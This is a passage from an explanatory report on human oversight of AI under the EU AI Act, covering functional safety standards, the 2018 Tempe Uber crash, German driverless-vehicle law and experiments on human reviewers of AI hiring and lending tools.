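The report's successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but needs less agreement among national bodies than a full standard. AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series in a joint working group, as ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part explains. Companies are meant to use the requirements alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part.

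At the end of May 2026, Belliardi still listed all three parts as in progress. The third part was at the committee-draft stage, and its comment period had closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the Serbian catalogue. The related documents stand as follows:

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Risks, methods and designs, without requirements | Available since January 2024 |
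| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Requirements | In progress in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 | Guidance, including on how security threats affect safety | In progress in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, in progress in May 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Available since December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Available since 2024 |

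The functional safety consultancy exida (2025) expects the next edition of IEC 61508 to include the content of TR 5469 as requirements. None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Unlike the SIL table, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to build an assurance argument for each project. According to the specification, as quoted in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025), "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk of an AI system acceptably low. An assurance argument is a structured case that begins with a claim, such as "the system detects pedestrians in time". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones, supports them with evidence and deals with the remaining doubts.

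Two older standards cover the rest of the vehicle. According to Joyce and colleagues, ISO 26262 covers whether engineers have implemented a function correctly, and ISO 21448 covers whether the function as specified is safe enough. A brake assistant could work as specified and still be dangerous because nobody specified what it should do in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses whether one can trust the AI's decisions. Joyce and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, also recommend it as an interim solution for aerospace and other fields. An assurance argument is more flexible than a failure rate, but two assessors may disagree about whether it is convincing.

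ISO/IEC TS 8200 is closer to the stop button in Article 14. It deals with controllability, the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how an AI system works. The specification covers whether one can observe the system's state, how control passes to a person and back, what resources the transfer uses, and how to handle uncertainty during it. At the reactor, an operator who takes over from the AI controller would need to know the temperature, the valve positions and how long she has to act. The specification provides a framework for designing and testing such a handover, but it has no equivalent of the SIL scale for grading how reliable the handover is.

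The documents describe how to reduce the risk from an AI system and how to hand control to a person, but they do not settle how much risk reduction to credit to that person. Belliardi includes "humans in/on the loop" in a list of standards that manufacturing with AI still lacks. Until such a standard exists, a company that wants to include an overseer in its risk calculation can use the process industry's factor of ten or measure how well its own people perform.

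### Four objections and how far they reach

Critics doubt that a method based on valves and relays can deal with machine learning, partly because **learned models have no accepted failure rates**. Manufacturers know roughly how often a type of valve sticks because thousands of plants use it. A neural network is usually too new to have such a record. Belliardi also notes that its probabilistic behaviour makes its risk hard to quantify, and that engineers may not be able to reproduce an incident.

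Testing could in principle supply the number. To show with 95% confidence that a learned shutdown fails on no more than 0.0002 of demands, the plant would need about 15,000 independent test demands without a failure. At 0.5 real demands a year, one reactor would take 30,000 years to produce that many, so nearly all the tests would have to be simulations. TR 5469 accepts such statistical evidence only on the assumption that the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. According to Ladkin, statistical evaluation of safety-related software was still controversial in 2024.

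This objection is strong against using a learned model as the safety function, but weak when a conventional safety function guards the model. The company running the plant doesn't have to prove much about the AI controller if the shutdown is good enough. Even for a conventional controller, IEC 61508 doesn't let a company claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless it develops the controller as a safety system. The same limit would apply to an AI controller that performed perfectly in testing.

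A related objection is that **the faults of a learned model are systematic**. A trained network that misreads a certain pattern of sensor data will usually misread it every time, and three identical copies that vote will agree on the wrong answer. Joyce and colleagues point out that conventional safety work checks software against specified requirements, whereas a learned model is derived from training data. There is often no written rule to check it against.

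Defenders can reply that conventional software also has systematic faults, which IEC 61508 has always handled through careful development. TR 5469 extends this approach to AI. For each hazard, developers should check that the training and test data include the relevant situations in enough variety. If they use several models, different teams can train them on different data to make shared faults less likely.

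The reply is only partly convincing, because correcting a learned model is less predictable than correcting a program. A programmer who replaces the Fahrenheit figure knows which line has changed, but adding training data to fix one error in a model may weaken its response to another hazard, as ISO and IEC acknowledge in the report. The developer therefore has to test the model against all the hazards again after each fix.

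**Operating conditions also change**, and TR 5469 distinguishes two forms of drift. In data drift, the inputs change. For example, a plant replaces a sensor with a new type that gives slightly different readings, and the model no longer recognises what it learned. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, a machine now runs faster, so a distance that used to be safe for a worker no longer is. A conventional monitor with its own sensor is largely unaffected by data drift, but it is still vulnerable to concept drift. If the plant switches to a chemical that becomes dangerous at 170°C, a shutdown set to 180°C triggers too late, even if it works reliably.

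Updates cause similar problems. Joyce and colleagues expect the time between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. Suppose an update makes the AI controller overheat the vessel five times a year instead of once every two years. If the shutdown still fails on 0.0002 of demands, the expected rate of bursts rises to 0.001 a year, ten times what the plant decided to tolerate. Nobody would notice the increase from the accident record, because bursts would still average only one every 1,000 years.

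But the plant can count how often the shutdown acts. At the expected rate of 0.5 a year, three or more shutdowns in one year would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Three shutdowns would therefore be a good reason to withdraw the update, even if each one worked perfectly. A human overseer has to check the count and needs the authority to act on it, but does not need quick reactions.

The objection with the widest consequences for the AI Act is that **the method counts only physical harm**. TR 5469 follows IEC 61508 in defining harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. This definition excludes an unfair loan refusal, although such a refusal can violate a fundamental right that Article 14 protects.

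One could widen the definition to cover rights, as the drafters of the European standards have done, and the arithmetic would work for any countable event. But a safety function needs an agreed trigger, such as a temperature of 180°C, and there is none for unfairness. Functional safety therefore helps a provider much less with protecting rights than with preventing burst vessels.

### The engineers' dispute of October 2025

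While the working group was drafting TS 22440, safety engineers argued on a public mailing list about whether the effort made sense. Kindermann (2025) defended it in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He is involved in the work and is head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German sensor manufacturer.

Kindermann argues that if an accident happened today, people would ask an engineer why he took the risk of using AI in a safety function, but that one day they may ask why he did not use an AI that would have prevented the accident. Some of his colleagues believe that day will never come, while others think it has already come for applications simpler than self-driving cars. Either way, he objects to people who "put some data into a system and cheer" when it behaves nicely. He wants AI developers to adopt the habits of functional safety, such as managing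 requirements and versions and proving that a concept is valid.

Chambers (2025), who has worked on safety-critical systems for 50 years, replied in the same thread that attempts to write functional safety standards for AI driving systems seemed "fruitless". Chambers argued that nobody fully understands how these systems work, that they have proved unreliable, and that the best way to reach the highest safety levels is to remove the AI altogether.

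The two positions differ less than they seem to. ISO and IEC's own TR 5469 has no methods for Class III technology inside a safety function, which is consistent with Chambers' doubts about such systems. The guarding design removes the AI from the protective function but keeps it in the controller. The remaining disagreement is about systems that cannot recognise a hazard without AI. Chambers expects trustworthy neural networks to arrive eventually but sees no point in writing standards before they do. Neither engineer presented failure data, but Kindermann's case for writing standards now seems stronger, because companies already use such systems and even an incomplete standard could require them to document what they have tested.

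In the same thread, Chambers argued that drivers cannot effectively supervise an automated car under all conditions, because a monotonous motorway slows their reactions. Chambers added that the technology, once mature, would probably prevent some of the resulting collisions. Hunter (2025), who shared the doubts about supervision, mentioned a system that tracks the driver's eyes and switches off the automated driving if the driver stops looking at the road. Hunter hoped that the manufacturer treated this check as a safety function too.

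Hunter's point applies to any calculation that gives credit to a person. Suppose the plant adds a device that checks whether the reactor's operator is awake, and the device is out of order a quarter of the time. She misses one demand in ten when it works and one in two when it doesn't, so she misses one in five on average, and the limit for the automatic shutdown falls from 0.002 to 0.001. The plant would have to maintain and test the device as carefully as the steam valve, because the operator's credit depends on it.

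## Driverless vehicles and the technical supervisor in German law

A well-documented case supports Chambers' doubt that people can keep supervising an automated car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency. Three years later, Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles that doesn't rely on constant watching in regular service. The vehicle has to bring itself to safety, and a person called the technical supervisor helps when it cannot continue.

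### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
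| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
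| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without predicting where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A check for broken parts would not have helped, because no sensor or system had failed.

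Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software paused whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

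By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the pause began. Full braking would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted at once. With a more realistic delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 31 km/h, half the actual speed.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit may have been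 smaller.

Without these systems, the operator was the main protection against any emergency that the software could not resolve within its braking limits. The process industry credits an operator with a tenfold risk reduction only if the operator has at least ten minutes to respond. In Tempe, the first signal came 0.2 seconds before impact. While the car was moving, the operator also spent 34% of the time looking down at the console, where her phone was streaming a television show.

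She had completed three weeks of training, driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for her performance. She would have passed a checklist of training and authority.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The crash therefore doesn't prove that constant monitoring is impossible. But the agency also described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, and faulted Uber for doing too little about it. The company had removed a second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed the videos of the remaining one. Afterwards it improved supervision by bringing back the second operator and monitoring attention in real time. It also made the car less dependent on supervision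 by re-enabling Volvo's braking and letting its own software brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

### A supervisor who need not watch

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, passed the autonomous-driving law on 20 May 2021 (*Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The law allows driverless vehicles on public roads, but only in areas that the authorities have approved for them.

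The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a government bill, defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must be able to drive without this person monitoring it continuously, so the supervisor is on the loop during normal driving.

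What replaces the constant watching is the minimal-risk condition, which is the law's version of a safe state. The vehicle stops by itself in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights. It must do this when:

- it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule;
- it reaches the limits of its system or of the approved area, or has a fault that impairs its driving;
- someone deactivates the autonomous driving;
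- it loses the radio link to the supervisor, or someone gains unauthorised access to the link;
- the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

The government's original definition covered the safety of other road users and third parties but not passengers. The transport committee added passengers, as the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021) shows, and gave them the power to deactivate the vehicle.

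A working radio link doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention. If the supervisor falls asleep at her desk, the vehicle keeps driving until it needs her, then stops and waits. That makes a sleeping supervisor much less dangerous than a sleeping operator in Tempe.

Under this arrangement, the supervisor does little to prevent collisions. The law requires her to deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, and to assess its status signals. In Tempe, the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a supervisor in a control room would have received no useful warning either. Pedestrian safety depends almost entirely on how well the manufacturer has built and tested the vehicle.

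### What the manufacturer must show

The transport ministry's implementing ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires the manufacturer to submit a functional safety concept with a hazard analysis. The ordinance presumes that the analysis is up to date if it follows ISO 26262, the vehicle standard for faults, or an early version of ISO 21448, the vehicle standard for gaps in the specification. The manufacturer must also use statistics from test drives or other recordings to support its claim that its list of dangerous scenarios is complete enough.

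The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) then checks the concept and chooses tests from the manufacturer's catalogue. It may deliberately cause faults or put the vehicle in surroundings it wasn't designed for. The tests have to be able to show that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver. This standard is demanding but at least measurable, since accident statistics exist for human drivers.

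Some of the pass criteria seem to have been written in response to the Tempe crash. At any speed at which it drives itself, the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who crosses at up to 7 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in so late that a collision is unavoidable, the self-driving vehicle must still brake to slow down as much as possible, taking account of the danger to its passengers. Uber's 2018 software would have failed both tests. A manufacturer may depart from the criteria but must justify doing so.

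The ordinance also requires the supervisor to have a degree or a technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a suitable driving licence and no more than three penalty points. She may use assistants with at least three years' experience in the transport or vehicle sector, who must pass a practical test with simulated malfunctions every year. The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, must have it checked every day before operation and fully examined every 90 days.

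These qualifications are better suited to an engineer who diagnoses a stationary vehicle than to someone who has to react within a second. They are also more specific than the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 of the AI Act.

Test vehicles are an exception. A company that tests autonomous driving on public roads must have a reliable technical supervisor on site who constantly monitors the vehicle. This is essentially the role of the operator in Tempe. Having a person there makes sense while the software is unproven, but this is also when the vehicle depends most on the supervisor's attention. The ordinance's section on test permits requires her to be able to override the system at any time, but doesn't mention any check on whether she is watching.

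### One blocked road

Suppose a driverless shuttle bus comes up behind a lorry that is unloading. The lorry blocks the lane, and a solid white line separates it from oncoming traffic. Under the law and the ordinance, the event could go like this:

1. The shuttle could pass only by crossing the line, which would break a traffic rule. It stops and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It alerts the supervisor, proposes to pass the lorry on the opposite side and sends data about the scene, for instance camera images.
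3. The supervisor contacts the passengers. She also examines why the shuttle stopped and whether it had to, and records the result.
4. She assesses the proposal. She may release it only if the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic.
5. The shuttle checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre itself. If a cyclist appears from behind the lorry, it stays where it is despite her approval.
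6. The keeper stores the time of the release.

A vehicle without conventional controls may leave the minimal-risk condition only when the technical supervisor initiates the move, which brings her into the loop. The law makes the vehicle wait for her decision only once it is standing still and she has time to think.

Either the supervisor or the shuttle's software can stop the shuttle, but it moves again only if the supervisor releases the manoeuvre and the software's check passes it. This is an unusual kind of human control, since the machine can block what the person wants. It is sensible here because blocking a manoeuvre leaves the shuttle in its safe state. If the supervisor wrongly releases one dangerous manoeuvre in 50, and the software's check misses one in 100, only one in 5,000 gets through. As with the reactor's operator and shutdown, this holds only if the two don't rely on the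 same sensors, and the supervisor may see the street only through the shuttle's cameras.

Step 4 also depends on a change by the Bundestag committee. The government's bill required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed her to judge it. Read literally, this came close to requiring her to approve every manoeuvre. The committee added that she must assess the manoeuvre and that it must not endanger traffic safety. She is still under practical pressure to approve, because passengers and the traffic behind the shuttle are waiting.

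When the shuttle cannot work out a proposal, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the shuttle again checks and carries out itself. This differs from remote driving, in which a person controls the vehicle from a distance and which has had its own ordinance since 2025.

### Service so far

There has been little chance to see how this works in regular service. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a study by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), covers vehicles that can reach a safe state without a driver, which are Level 4 on a common six-level scale. At the end of May 2026, neither Level 3 nor Level 4 vehicles were on German roads in significant numbers. Many cities were running trials in public transport, and some German manufacturers planned to launch driverless taxis later that year.

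China and the United States are further ahead. Their private robotaxi fleets more than doubled in 2025 to a total of 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The ordinance sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, which is an important question for larger fleets. Suppose one supervisor is responsible for 20 shuttles, each shuttle needs her once every five hours, and each request takes three minutes. She gets four requests an hour, which keep her busy for 12 minutes. Then a storm brings down branches all over the city, and each shuttle needs help after every half hour of driving. She can handle 20 requests an hour, but the fleet would produce up to 40. On average, about half of the shuttles would be standing still, and each stop would last around 30 minutes.

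Stopping is a safe state for one vehicle on one street, but not always for a whole fleet, because stationary shuttles can block an ambulance. The ordinance requires the keeper to have a vehicle removed immediately if its stop endangers traffic, which is hard to do for ten vehicles at once. An operator's average rate of remote assistance would therefore be a poor measure of whether it has enough supervisors, and the rate in its busiest hour matters more.

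The data for such a check should exist, because the law requires keepers to store the number and times of released manoeuvres and to give these to the authorities when they need them. The authorities may share non-personal data with universities and other public research bodies. These provisions do not require operators to publish how often their vehicles needed help.

In February 2026, the digital industry association Bitkom proposed allowing a legal person, such as a company, to be the technical supervisor (*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*). This could make shift work easier to organise, since the supervisor would no longer change at the end of each shift. But someone would still have to look at the camera images and judge each manoeuvre, and it could become harder to establish who that was. The ordinance already lets a supervisor use assistants, so the case for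 the change seems weak unless a named person remains responsible for each release.

### The UN regulation

According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, studies and companies describe the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the biggest obstacle to a wide rollout. EU type-approval is valid in all member states, but for Level 4 vehicles it is limited to small series of up to 1,500.

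A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems could help. The UN forum for vehicle rules approved it in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the 62 contracting parties object, which would take 13 objections. This seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. The regulation should therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027. A vehicle approved in one of these countries could then be sold in the others without further checks.

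Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains. They must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver. The German ordinance is slightly stricter, because it requires more safety than human drivers provide. Under the global rules, manufacturers must also keep monitoring the system's performance on the road and equip the vehicle to record safety data. These rules concern the vehicle and its manufacturer, so national law will probably still determine who may supervise a fleet.

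### Why the model carries over only in part

The German law is probably the closest existing match for what ETSI had in mind. It relies mostly on functional safety, and a natural person supervises without taking part in each decision. The law also specifies who this person is, when she acts and what information she gets, which ETSI's three sentences left out.

Article 14, however, applies to road vehicles only indirectly. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adds rules on AI to the EU's type-approval law. The German arrangement is therefore not an example of compliance with Article 14, and a German approval doesn't show that the same arrangement would satisfy the article in a bank.

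The model also relies on features of driving that many other tasks lack. Engineers know most of the ways a vehicle can hurt people, and they can test for them. The Tempe crash shows that a design can still omit an ordinary event. For a loan tool, the list of possible harms is less certain, and people disagree about what belongs on it.

A driverless vehicle can also reach a safe state most of the time. Stopping a shuttle behind a lorry delays its passengers by a few minutes, but stopping a loan tool does not undo its wrong refusals.

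German lawmakers turned one question of fundamental rights into a design rule. If a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, its software may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The rule works because it forbids the software from using certain information at all. Fairness in lending is harder to turn into such a rule, because a tool that is not given an applicant's ethnic origin can still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes or job histories.

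The biggest difference is how the supervisor learns that something needs her attention. The shuttle can detect that a lorry is blocking its lane, and then stop and alert her. A loan tool that misreads a freelancer's income has no comparable signal, so it will not alert its supervisor to the mistake.

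## Human reviewers in hiring and lending

Hiring and lending tools rarely flag their own mistakes, so employers and banks usually rely on a person to check the results. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. Experiments suggest that such reviewers often fail to correct a tool's bias and sometimes add their own, although recruiters at a Danish job portal made the AI's suggestions fairer.

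### One recruiter, 400 applications

Suppose a company gets 400 applications for ten trainee posts. Its AI tool extracts the facts from each CV, scores how well they match the job description and shortlists the 40 highest-scoring applicants. A recruiter confirms the list, and the other 360 people get a rejection. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process that they studied with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

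The recruiter is in the loop, because no letter goes out until she confirms the list. If she has four hours, she can spend six minutes on each of the 40 shortlisted applicants, or 36 seconds on each if she reads all 400. She will probably read only the 40. She may then notice a weak applicant whom the tool ranked too high, but she will miss any good applicant whom it wrongly left off the shortlist.

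Reading a random sample of 20 rejected applications would help a little. If 18 of the 360 rejected applicants deserved a place on the list, the sample would contain one of them on average, but about a third of the time it would contain none.

Several parties share responsibility for overseeing the tool:

| Party | Role in oversight |
|---|---|
| Maker of the language model inside the tool | Gives the tool's provider basic documentation |
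| Provider of the tool | Builds in the means to understand, override and stop it, and writes the instructions |
| Employer, as deployer | Appoints competent recruiters with authority, monitors the tool, suspends it if it presents a risk, and explains decisions to applicants who ask |
| Recruiter | Judges the applications and overrides the tool where necessary |

The Act places no duty on the recruiter personally, since she works under her employer's authority. She depends on information from everyone above her in the table. The provider remains responsible for the tool even if another company made the language model, but that company has to give its detailed technical documentation only to the authorities. If the provider cannot find out why the model gave a CV a low score, the recruiter is unlikely to either.

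Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's technical requirements into a checklist for providers, with 94 items and 488 questions. The questions include whether more than one person reviews each case and how the tool shows recruiters that two candidates' scores are too close to separate. The toolkit has not yet been tested in a user study, so nobody knows whether it improves oversight.

### Doubts before the AI Act

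In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He found that they relied on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Green argued that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. He wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify its use and show evidence that their form of oversight works.

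Two years later, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did worse in tasks that involved making decisions but better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better.

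This is a problem for human oversight, because companies tend to buy a tool when it outperforms their staff. But these experiments mostly measured how well people performed, not whether they discriminated. A recruiter who makes the shortlist slightly less accurate might still be worth having if she prevents discrimination. Later experiments tested whether reviewers prevent it.

### Fair and biased advice in Germany and Italy

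In the largest of these experiments, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the hiring test, they added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending test, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had done.

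They then trained a "generic" and a "fair" AI model for each test. The generic models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The fair models did not use either characteristic.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant, and the researchers told them whether relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who performed well. The average results were these:

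| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicants whom professionals hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants whom professionals chose for a loan | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by following the AI, especially the generic model. In the conference version of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues therefore attribute these choices to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

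The biased advice still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise equal. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, according to the conference version. A passage in the longer report describes only a weaker bias against men, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' own bias against Italians.

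These professionals often disagreed with the AI, but they were no more likely to reject its advice when it was discriminatory, so a high override rate does not prove that reviewers are protecting people from discrimination. They also rated the generic and fair models as equally fair, despite the warning. How much they said they relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it, so an employer cannot learn much about its recruiters' reliance on AI by asking them.

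The experiment was artificial, which limits how far its results apply to real recruiters. The professionals saw six characteristics of each applicant and no CV. Without AI they did no better than chance, so they had little expertise to weigh against its advice. The fair hiring model wasn't much use either, since the people it recommended solved 61.2 sums on average, compared with 61 for all applicants.

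Thirteen of the professionals also gave interviews. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The discriminatory model was also the more profitable one to follow, so a bank that pays its staff by loan performance and asks them to watch for discrimination gives them two goals that can conflict.

### Why some reviewers follow and others correct

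A 2025 American experiment found much stronger agreement with biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with a simulated language model. The candidates for jobs in 16 occupations were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, as the researchers explain in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI or with neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag.

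The difference from the European result may have to do with the candidates. If they are all equally good, no single recommendation looks wrong, and a participant has little reason to reject it. The discrimination only becomes visible over many choices, so a recruiter looking at one shortlist would also have difficulty detecting it.

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters did correct some of the AI's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could view or skip the list, then search the database and contact suitable people. The search results did not show names, photos or gender.

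The study measured fairness by dividing the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means that both had the same chance. In the 37,070 searches where recruiters looked at the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top candidates and 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. Among those contacted, it was 0.79 for people picked from the AI's list and 0.88 for people the recruiters found by searching afterwards. All four figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement.

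The comparison with recruiters who skipped the list, whose ratio was 0.81, is weaker evidence because recruiters decided when to use the AI, partly based on how difficult the job seemed. The ratio also treats every available CV as a possible candidate, without checking who was qualified. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company doesn't know who got the jobs. Even after human review, men had the better chance in 85% of job categories.

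Still, the result fits the way these recruiters work. They saw about 106 CVs per vacancy, opened 24 and contacted 23, and they could add people the AI had left out. The recruiter with the list of 40 can only confirm or remove names. An employer that wants the Danish result should probably let her search all 400 applications and give her time to do it.

A better tool could weaken this effect. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI. Its author compared this to falling asleep at the wheel.

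### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. The operator in the Tempe crash later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

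The recruiter could end up in the same position. If the tool ranks women too low and she confirms the list, her employer can tell a court that a person made the decision. The provider can point out that it warned users in its instructions not to rely too much on the ranking. But she had six minutes per applicant and never saw the women in the rejected pile.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", a word modelled on "greenwashing", to describe companies mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. They also see a legal incentive for this, because some data protection rights apply only to fully automated decisions. They advise looking for evidence that the person has any effect on the outcome.

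One reply is that a reviewer gives the affected person someone to appeal to. Suppose the tool fails to read a two-column CV and misses eight years of work experience. The applicant can explain this to a reviewer, who can check the CV and reopen the case, even if the tool's designers never considered two-column CVs. But this works only if the applicant suspects a mistake and the reviewer has the authority to correct it. It would also be better if someone other than the recruiter who confirmed the list handled the appeal.

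Defenders of human review also argue that better interfaces, training and authority can make it effective. The Danish results partly support this, since the recruiters could not see candidates' names, could search freely and made the final decision. The European experiment suggests that information alone is not enough, because the professionals knew which AI could lead them to discriminate, yet followed it just as often.

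These replies are good reasons to invest in human review, but they don't justify relying on a reviewer who has no time or authority. An employer could answer the charge of humanwashing by recording how often its recruiters change the tool's results and having someone check whether the changes were right. The European experiment shows that the override rate alone wouldn't be enough.

### Hazard, tolerable rate and safe state

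If human reviewers are unreliable, an automatic safeguard could perhaps do part of their work, as ETSI suggested. Recital 75 of the AI Act, on robustness, mentions "fail-safe plans" that interrupt a system when anomalies occur or it operates outside set limits. A safety engineer would start by defining the hazard, the tolerable rate of harm and the safe state.

The tool poses at least two hazards. It may put a whole group at a disadvantage, for example after an update that lowers the scores of people with career breaks, who are more often women. It may also misjudge one person, like the applicant with the two-column CV. An automatic safeguard is much more likely to catch the group problem, because that problem shows up in the statistics.

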